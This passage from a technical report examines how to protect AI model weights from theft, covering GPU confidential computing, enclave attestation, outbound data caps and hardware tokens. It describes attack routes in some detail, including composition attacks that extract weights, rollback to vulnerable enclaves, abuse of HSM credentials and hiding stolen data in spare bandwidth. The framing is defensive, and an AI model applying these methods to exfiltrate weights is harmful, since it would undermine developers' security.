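Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100 by reading all 16 megabytes of the GPU's register space from the host, in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. With confidential mode off, about 8% of locations returned values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those 1,042 are sensitive. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them.

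They also traced six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found security gaps in several. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the information about the command queue readable. A host could read this information to follow the driver's activity, or change it so that commands run twice, out of order or not at all. The timing of some transfers could reveal their size. The signals the GPU sends when it finishes wiping a piece of memory also had no protection against tampering.

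None of these gaps exposed the weights. However, the researchers rated the security of the route that matters most here as unknown because its software is closed. This route carries data for programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, and the researchers saw it obtain encryption keys and call encryption functions. The slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* conclude that confidential mode protects bulk data "but not always the context around it", which is a reasonable summary of the evidence for one H100. None of the work described here is a comparable study of Blackwell's protections.

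### GPU memory and NVLink on Hopper and Blackwell

The weights may stay in GPU memory for weeks, and published accounts differ on whether that memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, and that Blackwell's B100 encrypts both. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both generations control access to GPU memory but do not encrypt its contents, because encrypting every access would slow the chip too much.

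Nertney and Mandakolathur write in NVIDIA's documents that NVLink traffic between GPUs is unencrypted when a confidential virtual machine uses eight Hopper GPUs, but encrypted in the equivalent Blackwell mode.

The documents are less clear about memory encryption. The white paper mentions keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but it never describes encryption between a B100 or B200 and its memory. The August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a smaller server card, encrypts traffic to its external memory chips, but the entry for the B200 contains no such statement.

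A plausible reason for the difference is where the memory sits. The RTX card's memory chips are on the circuit board, where someone could attach a probe to the wiring. The H100 and B200 have memory inside the same sealed package as the processor, which is much harder to reach, and NVIDIA left the H100's memory unencrypted for that reason. It is safest to assume that a B200 also holds the weights as plaintext behind access controls. *CloakLM* therefore seems to be right about the large data-centre chips, but its statement is too broad to cover all of Blackwell.

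| Data | H100 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) | RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| In GPU memory | Access control only | Access control, no documented encryption | Encrypted |
| Between GPUs over NVLink | Unencrypted | Encrypted | No NVLink |

Encrypting GPU memory would make little difference to an intruder who controls the host remotely, because the GPU decrypts the data whenever it reads it. If a flaw in the firewall let the host make the GPU read the protected region, the host would probably receive decrypted weights. Encryption mainly helps against someone who probes the memory physically.

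NVLink matters for any large model. Eight 80-gigabyte H100s hold 640 gigabytes, too little for a one-terabyte model. NVIDIA's white paper describes a confidential virtual machine with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but the release notes from the same month listed a temporary limit of one GPU per machine. Verda now offers customers confidential machines with several B200s or B300s.

### Native and bridged accelerators

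An accelerator natively supports confidential computing if it can isolate its own memory, decrypt incoming data and attest its own state. NVIDIA's confidential mode does all three, but it still needs a second enclave on the CPU. The weights are readable inside the confidential virtual machine before they reach the GPU, so a flaw in TDX or SEV-SNP can expose them even if the GPU works perfectly. Gu and colleagues cite twelve papers that found flaws in one or the other.

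Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a stricter arrangement in which the key service releases the data key directly to the accelerator. The CPU would only forward ciphertext, so neither it nor its operating system would need to be trusted with the weights. NVIDIA's GPUs don't currently work this way.

An accelerator without native enclave support can still be bridged to an enclave on the processor. Either the hardware or hypervisor gives the enclave exclusive access to the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine to which the accelerator belongs serves as the enclave. The weights cross the bus unencrypted in both cases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" and mention side channels as one weakness. The accelerator also can't prove its state, so the developer has to trust whoever supplies and configures it.

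Bridging is useful because developers run models on several kinds of chip, some of which don't fully support confidential computing. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system that the company was building for this situation. A small program, the loader, runs in a separate virtual machine, where it decrypts the weights, sends them to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. Most of the inference server runs outside that machine and treats the loader as if it were an accelerator.

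The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them. Engineers can therefore change the rest of the inference server often without adding to the code that can read the weights. An intruder who takes over the outer server can send requests to the loader but can't make it run their own program.

Anthropic acknowledged that this design did not yet keep out the hypervisor. Methods for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not well established in June 2025, so the company would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. It described the work as early research. The loader protects the weights from a compromised inference server but not from an attacker who controls the hypervisor.

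### The code inside the enclave

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can read the weights, prompts or answers to run inside the attested machine. This includes the inference server and, in practice, an operating system, the GPU driver and many machine-learning libraries. All of that code becomes part of the trusted base, meaning everything whose failure would break the protection. Anthropic's loader is an attempt to keep this base small.

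Attestation identifies the code that started, but doesn't show whether someone has since taken control of it. If an intruder uses a malicious prompt to exploit a flaw in the inference server, the machine's launch measurement stays the same and the key service still approves it.

The host is also well placed to attack the enclave's software because it carries all the enclave's traffic and can pose as any server the enclave tries to contact. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about flaws in the programs that look up internet addresses, set up encrypted connections or contact the key service. For example, a program that fails to check a server's certificate could let the host intercept the exchange with the key service. The two companies recommend removing every unneeded program and restricting which services the enclave can reach. For SL5, RAND recommends having a team of experts search for undiscovered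 flaws in the components that protect the weights.

People can download and take apart the enclave image, which normally isn't secret, so the developer must not put keys or model details in it. The image should contain only a general-purpose loader that receives these after attestation. The developer can then use the same audited image for many models.

### Building the enclave

An image's hash is useful only if the developer knows which source code the image was built from. An attacker who controls the build server can add a backdoor after the engineers have reviewed the code. The developer will then approve the hash of the altered image, and the image will pass attestation.

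Reproducible builds reduce this risk. They always produce a byte-for-byte identical image from the same source code, so someone else can build the image on another machine and compare the hashes. Every stage must be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the enclave, and even a timestamp or a different library version can break the match.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic present this mainly as a way for companies that don't trust each other to agree on an image. It also helps a developer that builds its own image, because an attacker would have to compromise two separate build systems in the same way. It gives no protection if both systems download the same malicious compiler or library. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk that showed that tools for building Intel SGX enclaves were being downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network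 could have replaced them.

If a build isn't reproducible, auditors can use software to compare the finished program with the source code, but this takes more work and leaves more room for doubt. Trail of Bits treated the lack of reproducible builds in Meta's service as a high-severity problem because changing a single instruction might be enough to create a backdoor. Meta had made only partial progress toward reproducible builds by late 2025. If a company of that size found it difficult, it is unlikely to be routine for a smaller developer.

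### Debug mode and the verifier

Engineers need to inspect an enclave while they develop it, so many enclaves have a debug mode that lets the host look inside. The attestation should show when this mode is on, and the key service has to refuse to release keys to any enclave running in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a service that releases the data key to an enclave in debug mode would probably also allow decryption outside any enclave.

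NVIDIA's equivalent is a developer-tools mode that keeps encryption on but restores access to the performance counters. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in this mode fails attestation. However, the GPU is already marked as ready, so it will accept work if nobody checks its attestation. Even in full confidential mode, a user can mark the GPU as ready by hand. The key service should therefore check the signed report and not rely on whether the GPU accepts work.

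The verifier is a small piece of software, but if it checks a signature incorrectly, an attacker's image can pass as an approved one. The verifier also depends on the chip makers. NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware, issues its certificates and publishes the hashes that count as correct. Anyone who gained control of the relevant signing keys could make a fake device look genuine.

Attestation doesn't protect against a stolen administrator account. Someone who can edit the release policy can add the hash of their own image and receive the data key in an enclave they control, so the developer still needs a second person to approve such changes. Anthropic has said it is exploring designs in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers, which would make a single stolen account less useful.

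### Retired enclaves that can still obtain keys

A developer that replaces a flawed enclave image on all its servers is still exposed if the key service's policy includes the old image's hash. An attacker who controls a host can start the old version, which will pass attestation because its hash is still approved. The key service will then release the data key to an enclave with a known vulnerability. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and describe the possible effects as devastating.

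The attacker needs the old image, suitable hardware and access to the key service, but doesn't need to find a new flaw. The developer has to revoke the old version's permission to obtain keys, because replacing the software on every server doesn't stop the attacker from running the old image again.

Refusing keys to an old image is simple when the policy lists individual hashes. A policy that accepts any image with the developer's signature is riskier because the signature on the old image remains valid, so the developer has to add a minimum version number or a list of revoked images. The same applies to firmware, and NVIDIA's verifier should reject a GPU whose certificates the company has revoked.

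During an update, some servers run the old image and others the new one. If operators withdraw the old image's permission to receive keys too early, servers still running it can't restart. Operators may also want to keep the old image authorized in case the new one fails. This is sensible for an ordinary update, but if the update fixes a security flaw, an attacker could use the old image to exploit the flaw again. Withdrawing permission also doesn't stop an attacker from using a data key they already have.

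### What NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states what its reference design is meant to stop. The list includes a host administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory and an attacker who copies unencrypted weights from a disk. It also states what the design does not protect against:

- "a malicious guest image supplied by the model provider". This is mainly a risk to the customer's data. A developer that builds the image itself has more reason to worry about its build system.
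- "vulnerable inference code inside the CVM". CVM is short for confidential virtual machine. For the developer, this is probably the most important exclusion that an attacker could exploit remotely.
- "payload logging by the application itself". An application that records prompts or answers can expose them to whoever reads its logs.
- "a compromised attestation or key-release administrator". This person can approve the wrong software.
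- "side channels, or physical attack". Someone might infer secrets from timing or power use, or tamper with the machine directly.

The operator can also switch the machine off or block its network, since confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a service stays available. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* makes the model provider responsible for hardening the guest image, so a developer can't treat the reference design as a finished product.

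NVIDIA's documents differ about physical attacks. The white paper lists protection against basic ones as a goal, including devices that intercept data on the PCIe or memory connections, and excludes only "sophisticated physical attacks". The threat model excludes all physical attacks. It is safer to assume the broader exclusion, particularly because TEE.fail shows that a device on the memory connection can be used to extract secrets from enclaves.

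In NVIDIA's main use of the design, a developer installs a model in a customer's data centre. NVIDIA expects the owner of the infrastructure to try to steal the weights, and that owner can open the servers. RAND requires protection against physical attacks at SL4 and SL5. Enclaves can keep the owner's administrators from reading the weights through software, but the developer needs locks, inspections or tamper-resistant equipment to protect against physical attacks by the owner's technicians.

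## The case for excluding the host and capping outbound data

Even with an attested enclave, the weights are temporarily unencrypted in the memory of a general-purpose processor, and a flaw in that processor's isolation can expose them. Some security engineers would keep unencrypted weights out of the host by decrypting them only inside the accelerator. They also assume that any barrier may fail, so they want to cap the rate of outgoing data so that stealing the weights would take months.

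The fullest statement of this view is the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released as version 0.1 in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit that began work in March 2025, and its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. The task force wants the laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chips. Chip makers' current products do not meet some of its requirements.

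### The accelerator as a separate security domain

Normally the host's driver loads data into the accelerator's memory, chooses what the accelerator runs and reads back the results. The draft calls for hardware that takes this control away from the host. The accelerator sets which regions of its memory the host can reach, and even an administrator on the host can't override this.

The weights arrive at the accelerator as ciphertext. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and it encrypts the results before restoring access. If it decrypted first and cut off access afterwards, a compromised host could copy the weights in between.

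To exclude the host, each accelerator needs an identity key, which the manufacturer fixes in the chip, and a key store that the host can't read. The accelerator can then attest its own state and receive the data key directly from the key service, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe. Large models run on many accelerators, so the chips must authenticate each other and encrypt the links between them without relying on the host.

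The draft also restricts what the accelerator runs. The chip must reject firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, because altered firmware could switch off all the other protections. Operators, the small programs that carry out single steps such as a matrix multiplication, need valid signatures too. Tamper protection has to cover not only the key store but also the compute cores and memory, where the weights are readable. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a mechanism but mention erasing sensitive data when the chip detects tampering.

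This design removes the host's processor, operating system, hypervisor and driver from the trusted base, but it makes security depend more on the chip maker. According to the draft, someone who alters a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other mechanism. Buyers are supposed to test a sample of delivered chips, for example by confirming that the host can't read protected memory and that unsigned firmware won't load. Such tests would catch a missing feature but probably not a well-hidden backdoor.

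Buyers also have to ask for these features early, because a chip maker can't add them once the design has gone to the factory. One of the draft's open questions is whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### Where Blackwell falls short

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs already have some of these features.

| Requirement in the draft | Blackwell in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Chip identity and attestation | Present |
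| Manufacturer-signed firmware only | Present |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Present for NVLink |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | Depends on an enclave on the host's processor |
| Verification of all code the accelerator runs | Depends on the same enclave |
| Protection against physical attack | Outside NVIDIA's threat model |

Thiergart and colleagues object to the dependence on the processor's enclave and to the exclusion of physical attacks. Their description of the memory isolation is a little compressed, because the firewall that blocks the host is part of the GPU. The design is weak because the GPU still accepts commands from a driver in the confidential virtual machine. Someone who breaks into that machine can read the weights as they load or use the driver to retrieve them from the GPU. In the design called for in the draft, the same attacker would get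 only ciphertext.

A laboratory that needs protection this year can't wait for new chips, so the objection mainly affects what it should ask suppliers to build next. Confidential mode is still much better than leaving GPU memory open to the host.

### Composition attacks

A host that can't read the accelerator's memory usually still queues the operations that produce each answer. In a composition attack, the host combines only approved operations, each working as intended, so that the output reveals the weights.

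Signing operators doesn't stop a host from extracting weights. Consider a signed operator that multiplies a weight matrix W by an input x and returns Wx. If x has a one in a single position and zeros everywhere else, Wx is exactly one column of W. Normally Wx would feed into many further layers and nobody outside would see it, but a host that can choose x and return Wx before those layers run learns that column.

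*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens et al., 2024) describes related attacks by a malicious host. The host could add a task that copies part of the weights into the answer, or declare that the answer is stored where the weights are. It could also drop a step, change the order or substitute a different operator. The loader that Anthropic was building in 2025 accepts only signed programs, but it could have similar problems if the untrusted server outside it chooses the programs' order and inputs.

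Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. Firmware on the accelerator can check that the whole sequence of tasks matches an approved one before running it. Alternatively, a developer can merge many operations into a fused kernel, a single program whose internal steps the host can't rearrange. The developer then has to verify that the kernels can't leak the weights, alone or in combination.

A laboratory can write fused kernels without the chip maker's help, but may have to rewrite and verify them again if the model's architecture changes. Both remedies suit inference better than research, because a trained model repeats much the same steps for every token. Researchers who fine-tune a model or study its internals change the operations often, and may have good reason to examine the values a security check would hide. The draft leaves open whether either remedy is practical for such research.

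### How Ascend-CC checks a model before decrypting it

Ascend-CC, a prototype from Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, runs on the Huawei Ascend 910A, an accelerator called a neural processing unit (NPU). Dhar and colleagues changed the chip's firmware and supporting software but not its hardware. They trust only the NPU and assume an attacker controls everything else on the host.

The system protects a model provider and a data provider, such as a customer, from the host and from each other. Each of them agrees a secret key with the NPU, here called K_M for the model provider and K_D for the data provider. The process then has six steps:

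1. The model provider encrypts the weights and the operators with K_M. It also computes a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that requires the key, over the operators B₁ to Bₙ in their correct order: S = MAC(K_M; B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ). It sends S to the data provider.
2. The host copies the encrypted model into the NPU's memory and queues the tasks. Each task includes the memory address where its operator starts.
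3. The host sends the list of addresses to the data provider, which uses K_D to compute one tag over the addresses and another over S.
4. When the host tells the NPU to run the model, the NPU first removes the host's access to the relevant memory.
5. The NPU checks the queued addresses against their tag. It then decrypts the operators, recomputes S and checks that as well.
6. If everything matches, the NPU decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts the answer with K_D before the host can read it.

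Adding, removing or reordering tasks changes the list of addresses, and substituting another operator changes S. If the host does any of these, the NPU stops before the weights are decrypted. If the checks succeed, the weights stay decrypted but inaccessible to the host until the session ends. Between requests, the NPU overwrites the old input with zeros and reopens only the memory that the host needs for the next input and the encrypted answer.

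The tags, as the paper describes them, cover the operators and their addresses. A task also contains the addresses of the data its operator will read, and the tags don't appear to cover those. Dhar and colleagues rely on a separate memory rule, which bars the host from copying out anything it sent in. That rule blocks a direct copy of the weights, but it may not stop an approved operator from reading weights in place of its proper input and writing them into the answer. The published security analysis is informal, so an outside reviewer would need to settle this before anyone relied on the design.

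### Ascend-CC's measured overhead

The prototype slowed inference very little. Dhar and colleagues generally measured an overhead below 0.1% for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The overhead was higher for GPT-Neo, which has only 125 million parameters and finishes so quickly that encryption takes up a larger share of the time. It was about 16% with 50 input tokens but 0.91% with about 2,000. GPT-Neo also took 50–71% longer to load, although loading normally took only about a quarter of a second.

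The overhead is low because the NPU decrypts the weights once and reuses them. After that, it only decrypts prompts and encrypts answers, which are far smaller. The encryption runs on four general-purpose cores already in the chip and peaked at 6.1 gigabytes per second. At that speed, decrypting enough weights to fill the card's 32 gigabytes of memory would take about five seconds.

Ascend-CC is good evidence that one accelerator can protect a model with little slowdown and without help from the host's processor. It doesn't show how much slower a model spread across a rack would run. The tests handled one request at a time on a single card, and a one-terabyte model would need at least 32 of them. The results therefore don't include the slowdown from encrypting traffic between accelerators, which the SL5 draft requires. The researchers also excluded side channels.

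### Accelerators from other makers

Dhar and colleagues compared thirteen systems, most of them academic, and found only two earlier ones that completely removed the host from the trusted base. One was ShEF, which uses reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), and the other used Graphcore's IPU, an AI accelerator, but needed substantial hardware changes. The model provider had to compile and encrypt the whole model in advance, so developers could no longer run operations interactively.

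Honeycomb, a research system for AMD GPUs, relies on the SEV-SNP family of protections for virtual machines, plus a security monitor and a program that checks GPU code. It therefore resembles NVIDIA's approach more than Ascend-CC's. SEV-SNP alone does not necessarily prevent the host from reading the accelerator's memory.

Amazon's Trainium accelerators run in servers built on Nitro, which Amazon designed to keep out its own operators. That helps a developer who distrusts Amazon's staff. It gives much less protection if an intruder takes over the developer's own operating system on the server, because that operating system controls the accelerator.

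The 2024 comparison omits Trainium and Google's TPUs. Dhar and colleagues expect their design to extend to GPUs and TPUs, since those also run models as sequences of tasks, but they tested it only on the Ascend chip. A general claim of support for confidential computing may refer only to the host's processor, so a buyer should ask each supplier whether the accelerator itself can block the host from its memory, hold its own keys and check the code it runs.

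### Limiting what can leave

The other half of the SL5 draft covers what happens after these protections fail. It places every machine that can read the weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network within a single building. Unlike a processor's enclave, a Weight Enclave may contain many servers. Data leaves it only through a boundary with a fixed maximum rate.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on outbound data, because an intruder with enough privileges can change a software rule but can't speed up a slow physical link. The cap also works without anyone noticing the theft or recognising the stolen data. Recognising it would be hard because the accelerators are supposed to encrypt their answers, and encrypted answers look the same as encrypted weights to a monitor at the boundary.

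If the weights occupy S bytes and the cap is R bits per second, sending them takes 8S/R seconds. The draft leaves each organisation to choose a threshold based on the model's size and the attackers it expects.

No cap on outbound data can stop a 32-byte data key from leaving, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the key and the encrypted copies outside the boundary are protected. The accelerator's private key store helps protect the key, and the developer could keep the stored copies behind the same cap.

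### Whether answers are much smaller than weights

The draft assumes that a model's weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and says that organisations need other controls if they are not. Text takes only about four bytes per token, but a popular service produces a lot of it.

| Outgoing data | Rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| A full one-gigabit link | 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours |
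| A service producing 1 million tokens a second | 4 MB/s | 2.9 days |
| A full one-megabit link | 125 kB/s | 93 days |
| A Weight Enclave producing 10,000 tokens a second | 40 kB/s | 289 days |

Every three days, the large service sends out as much data as its model's weights contain. A cap high enough for its normal traffic would give defenders less than three days to notice a thief who used the whole allowance. The assumption is much more plausible for the single Weight Enclave.

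Four bytes per token covers only the text. Services often send each token as a separate message with formatting and addressing information. If that raised the total to 200 bytes per token, the smaller Weight Enclave would send out a terabyte in 5.8 days. The developer can avoid this by sending bare text across the capped boundary and adding the rest outside. Images are harder to accommodate, since a one-megabyte picture uses as much of the allowance as 250,000 tokens.

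Thiergart and colleagues suggest shrinking the output by removing the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, combining results inside the Weight Enclave, or sending out only a plan for less capable models to carry out. If nine tenths of a model's tokens were hidden reasoning, removing them would allow a cap ten times lower. These measures fit internal research better than a public service whose customers want complete answers.

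### Spare capacity and compressed weights

A thief who used the entire allowance would block the real answers, and users would complain within minutes, so a careful thief would use only the spare capacity. Suppose the Weight Enclave produces 40 kilobytes of answers a second and has a cap of one megabit, or 125 kilobytes, a second. The thief could use the remaining 85 kilobytes a second to send out a terabyte in about 136 days without delaying any answers. With a cap only 20% above normal traffic, the same theft would take about four years.

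Demand varies, so an outbound cap that is tight at noon leaves spare bandwidth at night that a thief could use to send out data. The draft also recommends bandwidth accounting. An operator could compare the bytes that leave with the answers customers receive, and investigate any steady difference. A thief might still hide data inside answers to an account they control. The draft recommends checking for hidden data too, but this requires access to the answers before encryption or after decryption.

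The thief may also need to send less than a terabyte. Developers often round weights to fewer bits to save memory, and a thief can do the same before sending them. Rounding from eight bits per weight to four would halve the file and cut the transfer from 93 days to about 46. Rounding to two bits would cut it to 23 days, usually with a larger loss of quality, which the thief could try to repair with further training. The developer should therefore base the cap on the smallest copy still worth stealing, rather than the size of the stored files.

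Compressing the weights takes computing power, and a thief who can read them on a serving machine may have accelerators available. The draft's two measures reinforce each other because, if the accelerators run only approved code, the thief can't easily use them to compress the weights and may have to send them at full size under the outbound cap.

### Caps per Weight Enclave and caps per fleet

A service producing a million tokens a second could consist of 100 Weight Enclaves producing 10,000 each. An intruder in one enclave would need 289 days to take the weights at that enclave's full output rate. An intruder in all 100 could take a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in 2.9 days without exceeding any enclave's cap.

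The 100 Weight Enclaves probably run the same software, so one unknown flaw could open all of them. A developer therefore needs to limit the fleet's total outbound data as well as each site's. The total is harder to enforce with a simple device, because a system has to add up traffic from different buildings and cut it off when the sum is too high. Attackers could also target that system. Physical caps on each site and a central count that triggers an investigation seem a sensible compromise.

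Attackers in RAND's most capable category may spend years on one operation, so a delay of 289 days wouldn't necessarily deter them. To protect one terabyte for five years without relying on detection, the cap would have to be about 51 kilobits per second, enough for roughly 1,600 tokens a second, or 32 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second. That might suit a small research group, but no large public service could work within it. At higher rates, the cap mainly gives defenders time to notice the theft.

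A thief who loses access halfway keeps the data already sent. If the developer continues to serve the same weights, a later break-in can collect the rest. After discovering a partial theft, the developer should count the stolen data against all future limits for that model.

### Air gaps and public serving

In addition to the cap, the SL5 draft air-gaps the whole network around the Weight Enclaves, so it has no connection to outside networks. Staff can work from approved offices over encrypted links, but customers can't send requests over the internet. When a transfer between Weight Enclaves would exceed the cap, someone has to carry the data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible.

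The draft accepts the loss of public access because its main example is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. It predicts that such a laboratory will get more of its models' value from internal research than from customers. That may become true, but a laboratory that depends on sales can't adopt the draft for the models it sells. RAND's 2024 requirements were less strict, since they called for complete isolation only for weights outside production use.

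In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of the RAND study, is more open to connected systems. He recommends rate limits and carefully checked interfaces, with air gaps for the most flexible kinds of access to highly sensitive material. He also proposes small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them from scratch. He believes no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier system and defend it against the most capable states.

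For a public service, the practical version of this approach is a gateway that lets requests in and caps the data sent out in answers. This gives up the air gap, so strangers' requests reach software near the weights, and a single request can carry an exploit. The cap still slows any theft that follows. It offers less protection against someone who trains an imitation on the model's answers, because the gateway has to deliver those answers to users.

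### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic introduced an early form of the cap in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as part of a security standard meant to defend against criminals and other non-state attackers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that restrict the flow of data out of the environments where Anthropic's model weights are stored. The company called these controls more unusual and experimental than the other new ones.

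The limits were not yet low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed, even after a serious compromise, but Anthropic expected to reach that point over time. It planned to block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. Setting the limits had already required its engineers to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved detection. The company said it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, and that the limits were a step in that direction.

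The description gives no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It also leaves unclear whether the limits apply to each site or to the whole fleet. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security, but the controls it lists for them, such as audit logs and multi-party code review, don't explicitly include egress limits.

Anthropic may have tightened the limits since then. According to rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), concern about offensive cyber capabilities drove changes throughout the company's latest risk report, including its appendix on weight security.

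## Whether a hardware token can protect weights already in GPU memory

The accelerators specified in the SL5 draft are not on sale yet. A simpler approach uses hardware tokens, which any developer can buy today. The developer plugs one into each server, keeps the key on it, and lets the model run only while the token is present. Copy-protection dongles for expensive desktop software have worked on this principle for decades.

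The token does make stolen disks useless to a thief. It does much less for a model that is already running.

### Before, during and after unlocking

The YubiHSM 2 is a USB hardware token for servers. Its maker, Yubico, gives its total storage as 126 kilobytes, which is enough for keys but not for weights. Before the model starts, the token holds the wrapping key, and the host's disk holds only the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key.

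At start-up, the token unwraps the data key for the host, as a larger HSM would. While the model loads, the host's memory holds both that key and the decrypted weights.

Once the weights are in GPU memory, the GPU works without the token. The token still protects the wrapping key, but not the weights. A developer can program the inference server to shut down when someone removes the token, but that check runs on the host. An intruder in the kernel can disable it or copy the weights while the token is still plugged in.

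Encrypting a model's files doesn't protect its weights once they are loaded into memory. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, cite an earlier study of phone apps in which most left their models completely unprotected. The rest encrypted only the files, and attackers could still extract the weights from memory. *Tessera* (2026) reports recovering all the weights of three small networks from an NVIDIA Jetson board without exploiting any flaw, because the operating system lets an administrator read physical memory. The Jetson's processor and accelerator share one memory, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a server GPU. But in an ordinary deployment the host's driver can read the GPU's memory too. Serving software also makes the weights easy to find. According to *CloakLM*, programs such as PyTorch and vLLM store them in large contiguous blocks that don't move, and read them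 in a predictable order.

### Malware that uses the token as an unlocking service

An intruder who arrives before the model loads, or who also wants the key, can use the token directly. Programs use an authentication key to open a session with a YubiHSM 2. If the server has to restart unattended, that key must be stored on the host, where malware with administrator rights can read it. Because the token checks only that the caller has the right credential, the malware can then send the same wrapped data key as the inference server and receive the same decrypted key.

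The malware never obtains the wrapping key, but it can make the token unwrap every data key that the stolen credential covers. A larger HSM that checks only credentials has the same weakness.

Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 Product Overview* describes two features that limit the damage from a compromised host: separate permissions for each application and a tamper-evident log of every operation. Neither stops malware that waits for a genuine restart and then copies the data key from memory, and a larger HSM has the same limitation.

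Attestation addresses this failure because it lets the key service check which software is requesting a key. The protection then depends on the enclave, and a token alone can't provide it.

### The speed of a token in the loop

Keeping the weights encrypted in GPU memory and having a hardware token decrypt them whenever the GPU needs them would slow text generation unless the token could decrypt about as fast as the GPU reads memory. A dense model needs all its weights for every step of text generation. An H100 reads its memory at up to 3.35 terabytes a second, so one pass over a 70-gigabyte model takes about 21 milliseconds. A hardware token that decrypted one gigabyte a second would need 70 seconds. An answer of 130 steps, or roughly 100 words, would take about two and a half hours instead of just under three seconds.

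Most real devices are slower than one gigabyte a second. Microsoft rates its Azure Cloud HSM at 10,000 AES operations a second on 4-kilobyte pieces, or about 40 megabytes a second, though throughput may be up to three times higher when all three partitions are available. Thales lists 17,000 AES-GCM transactions a second for its fastest Luna 7 network HSM. Tom's Hardware's *Marvell Unveils LiquidSecurity 2 HSM* reports up to a million for a card aimed at large cloud companies. The YubiHSM 2 has a 12-megabit USB connection.

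| Device | Time to process 70 GB |
|---|---|
| H100 reading its own memory | 21 milliseconds |
| Marvell LiquidSecurity 2 | 17 seconds |
| Hypothetical device at 1 GB/s | 70 seconds |
| Thales Luna 7, fastest model | 17 minutes |
| Azure Cloud HSM | 29 minutes, or about 10 at best |
| YubiHSM 2 | 13 hours |

Thales and Marvell don't state how much data each operation covers, so the table assumes 4 kilobytes, as in Microsoft's figures. Larger pieces might go faster, but Marvell's card connects through eight PCIe 4.0 lanes, which carry about 16 gigabytes a second in each direction. Even at that limit, one pass would take 4.4 seconds, about 200 times as long as the GPU needs. The YubiHSM figure covers only the transfer to the token, and the decrypted weights would have to come back over the same connection.

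Manufacturers and cloud companies built these products to handle keys. AWS's *Request quotas* gives a shared limit of 10,000 requests per second as an example. The YubiHSM 2 takes about ten milliseconds to wrap a key with AES, which is fast enough for a server that needs one key at start-up.

Even an infinitely fast token would still send readable weights to the GPU or the host, where an intruder could record all of them during a single pass. To prevent that, the token would have to do the model's arithmetic itself.

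### Decrypting one layer at a time

Some designs decrypt only the layer in use and erase the decrypted copy afterwards. If a 70-gigabyte model had 80 equal layers, a snapshot of memory would contain about 0.9 gigabytes of readable weights. But the GPU uses all 80 layers at every step, so an intruder who can read memory continuously can collect the whole model during one step. The method helps mainly against someone who can read the memory only once, as in a cold boot attack.

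Wang and colleagues use on-demand decryption to run language models on phone-class chips. In their tests, starting an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch in protected memory added 11.6 seconds before the first word, of which decryption took 0.9 seconds. Their system overlaps loading, decryption and computation, and it cut the wait for the first word by 76–91% compared with a simple version that ran on the processor alone.

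Their system keeps the decrypted layers secret with TrustZone, Arm's hardware isolation, which blocks the phone's operating system from the memory that holds them. The layers stay in that memory until the answer is finished. Decrypting them on demand saves scarce memory on the phone, but without TrustZone a compromised operating system could read each layer as it was decrypted.

### Renewed permission and human touch

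A developer could instead require the server to get a new permit from the token every few minutes and to stop if it doesn't receive one. This limits how long the server can keep answering requests after the developer withdraws permission, provided nobody has tampered with its software. It doesn't prevent copying, because an intruder sending data out at ten gigabits a second could copy 70 gigabytes of weights in 56 seconds, well within a five-minute permit. Software on the host enforces the expiry, so an intruder who controls the kernel can also disable it. A GPU that erased its memory when a permit expired would be harder to defeat, but the intruder could still copy the weights before then.

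Requiring a person to touch the token stops malware from unlocking weights on its own. If 500 hosts each restart once a week, staff would have to approve about three requests an hour, day and night. With 10,000 hosts, they would have to approve about one a minute. The YubiHSM 2 is small enough to suit an internal USB port, but staff couldn't reach it there, so approval would have to go through a separate device.

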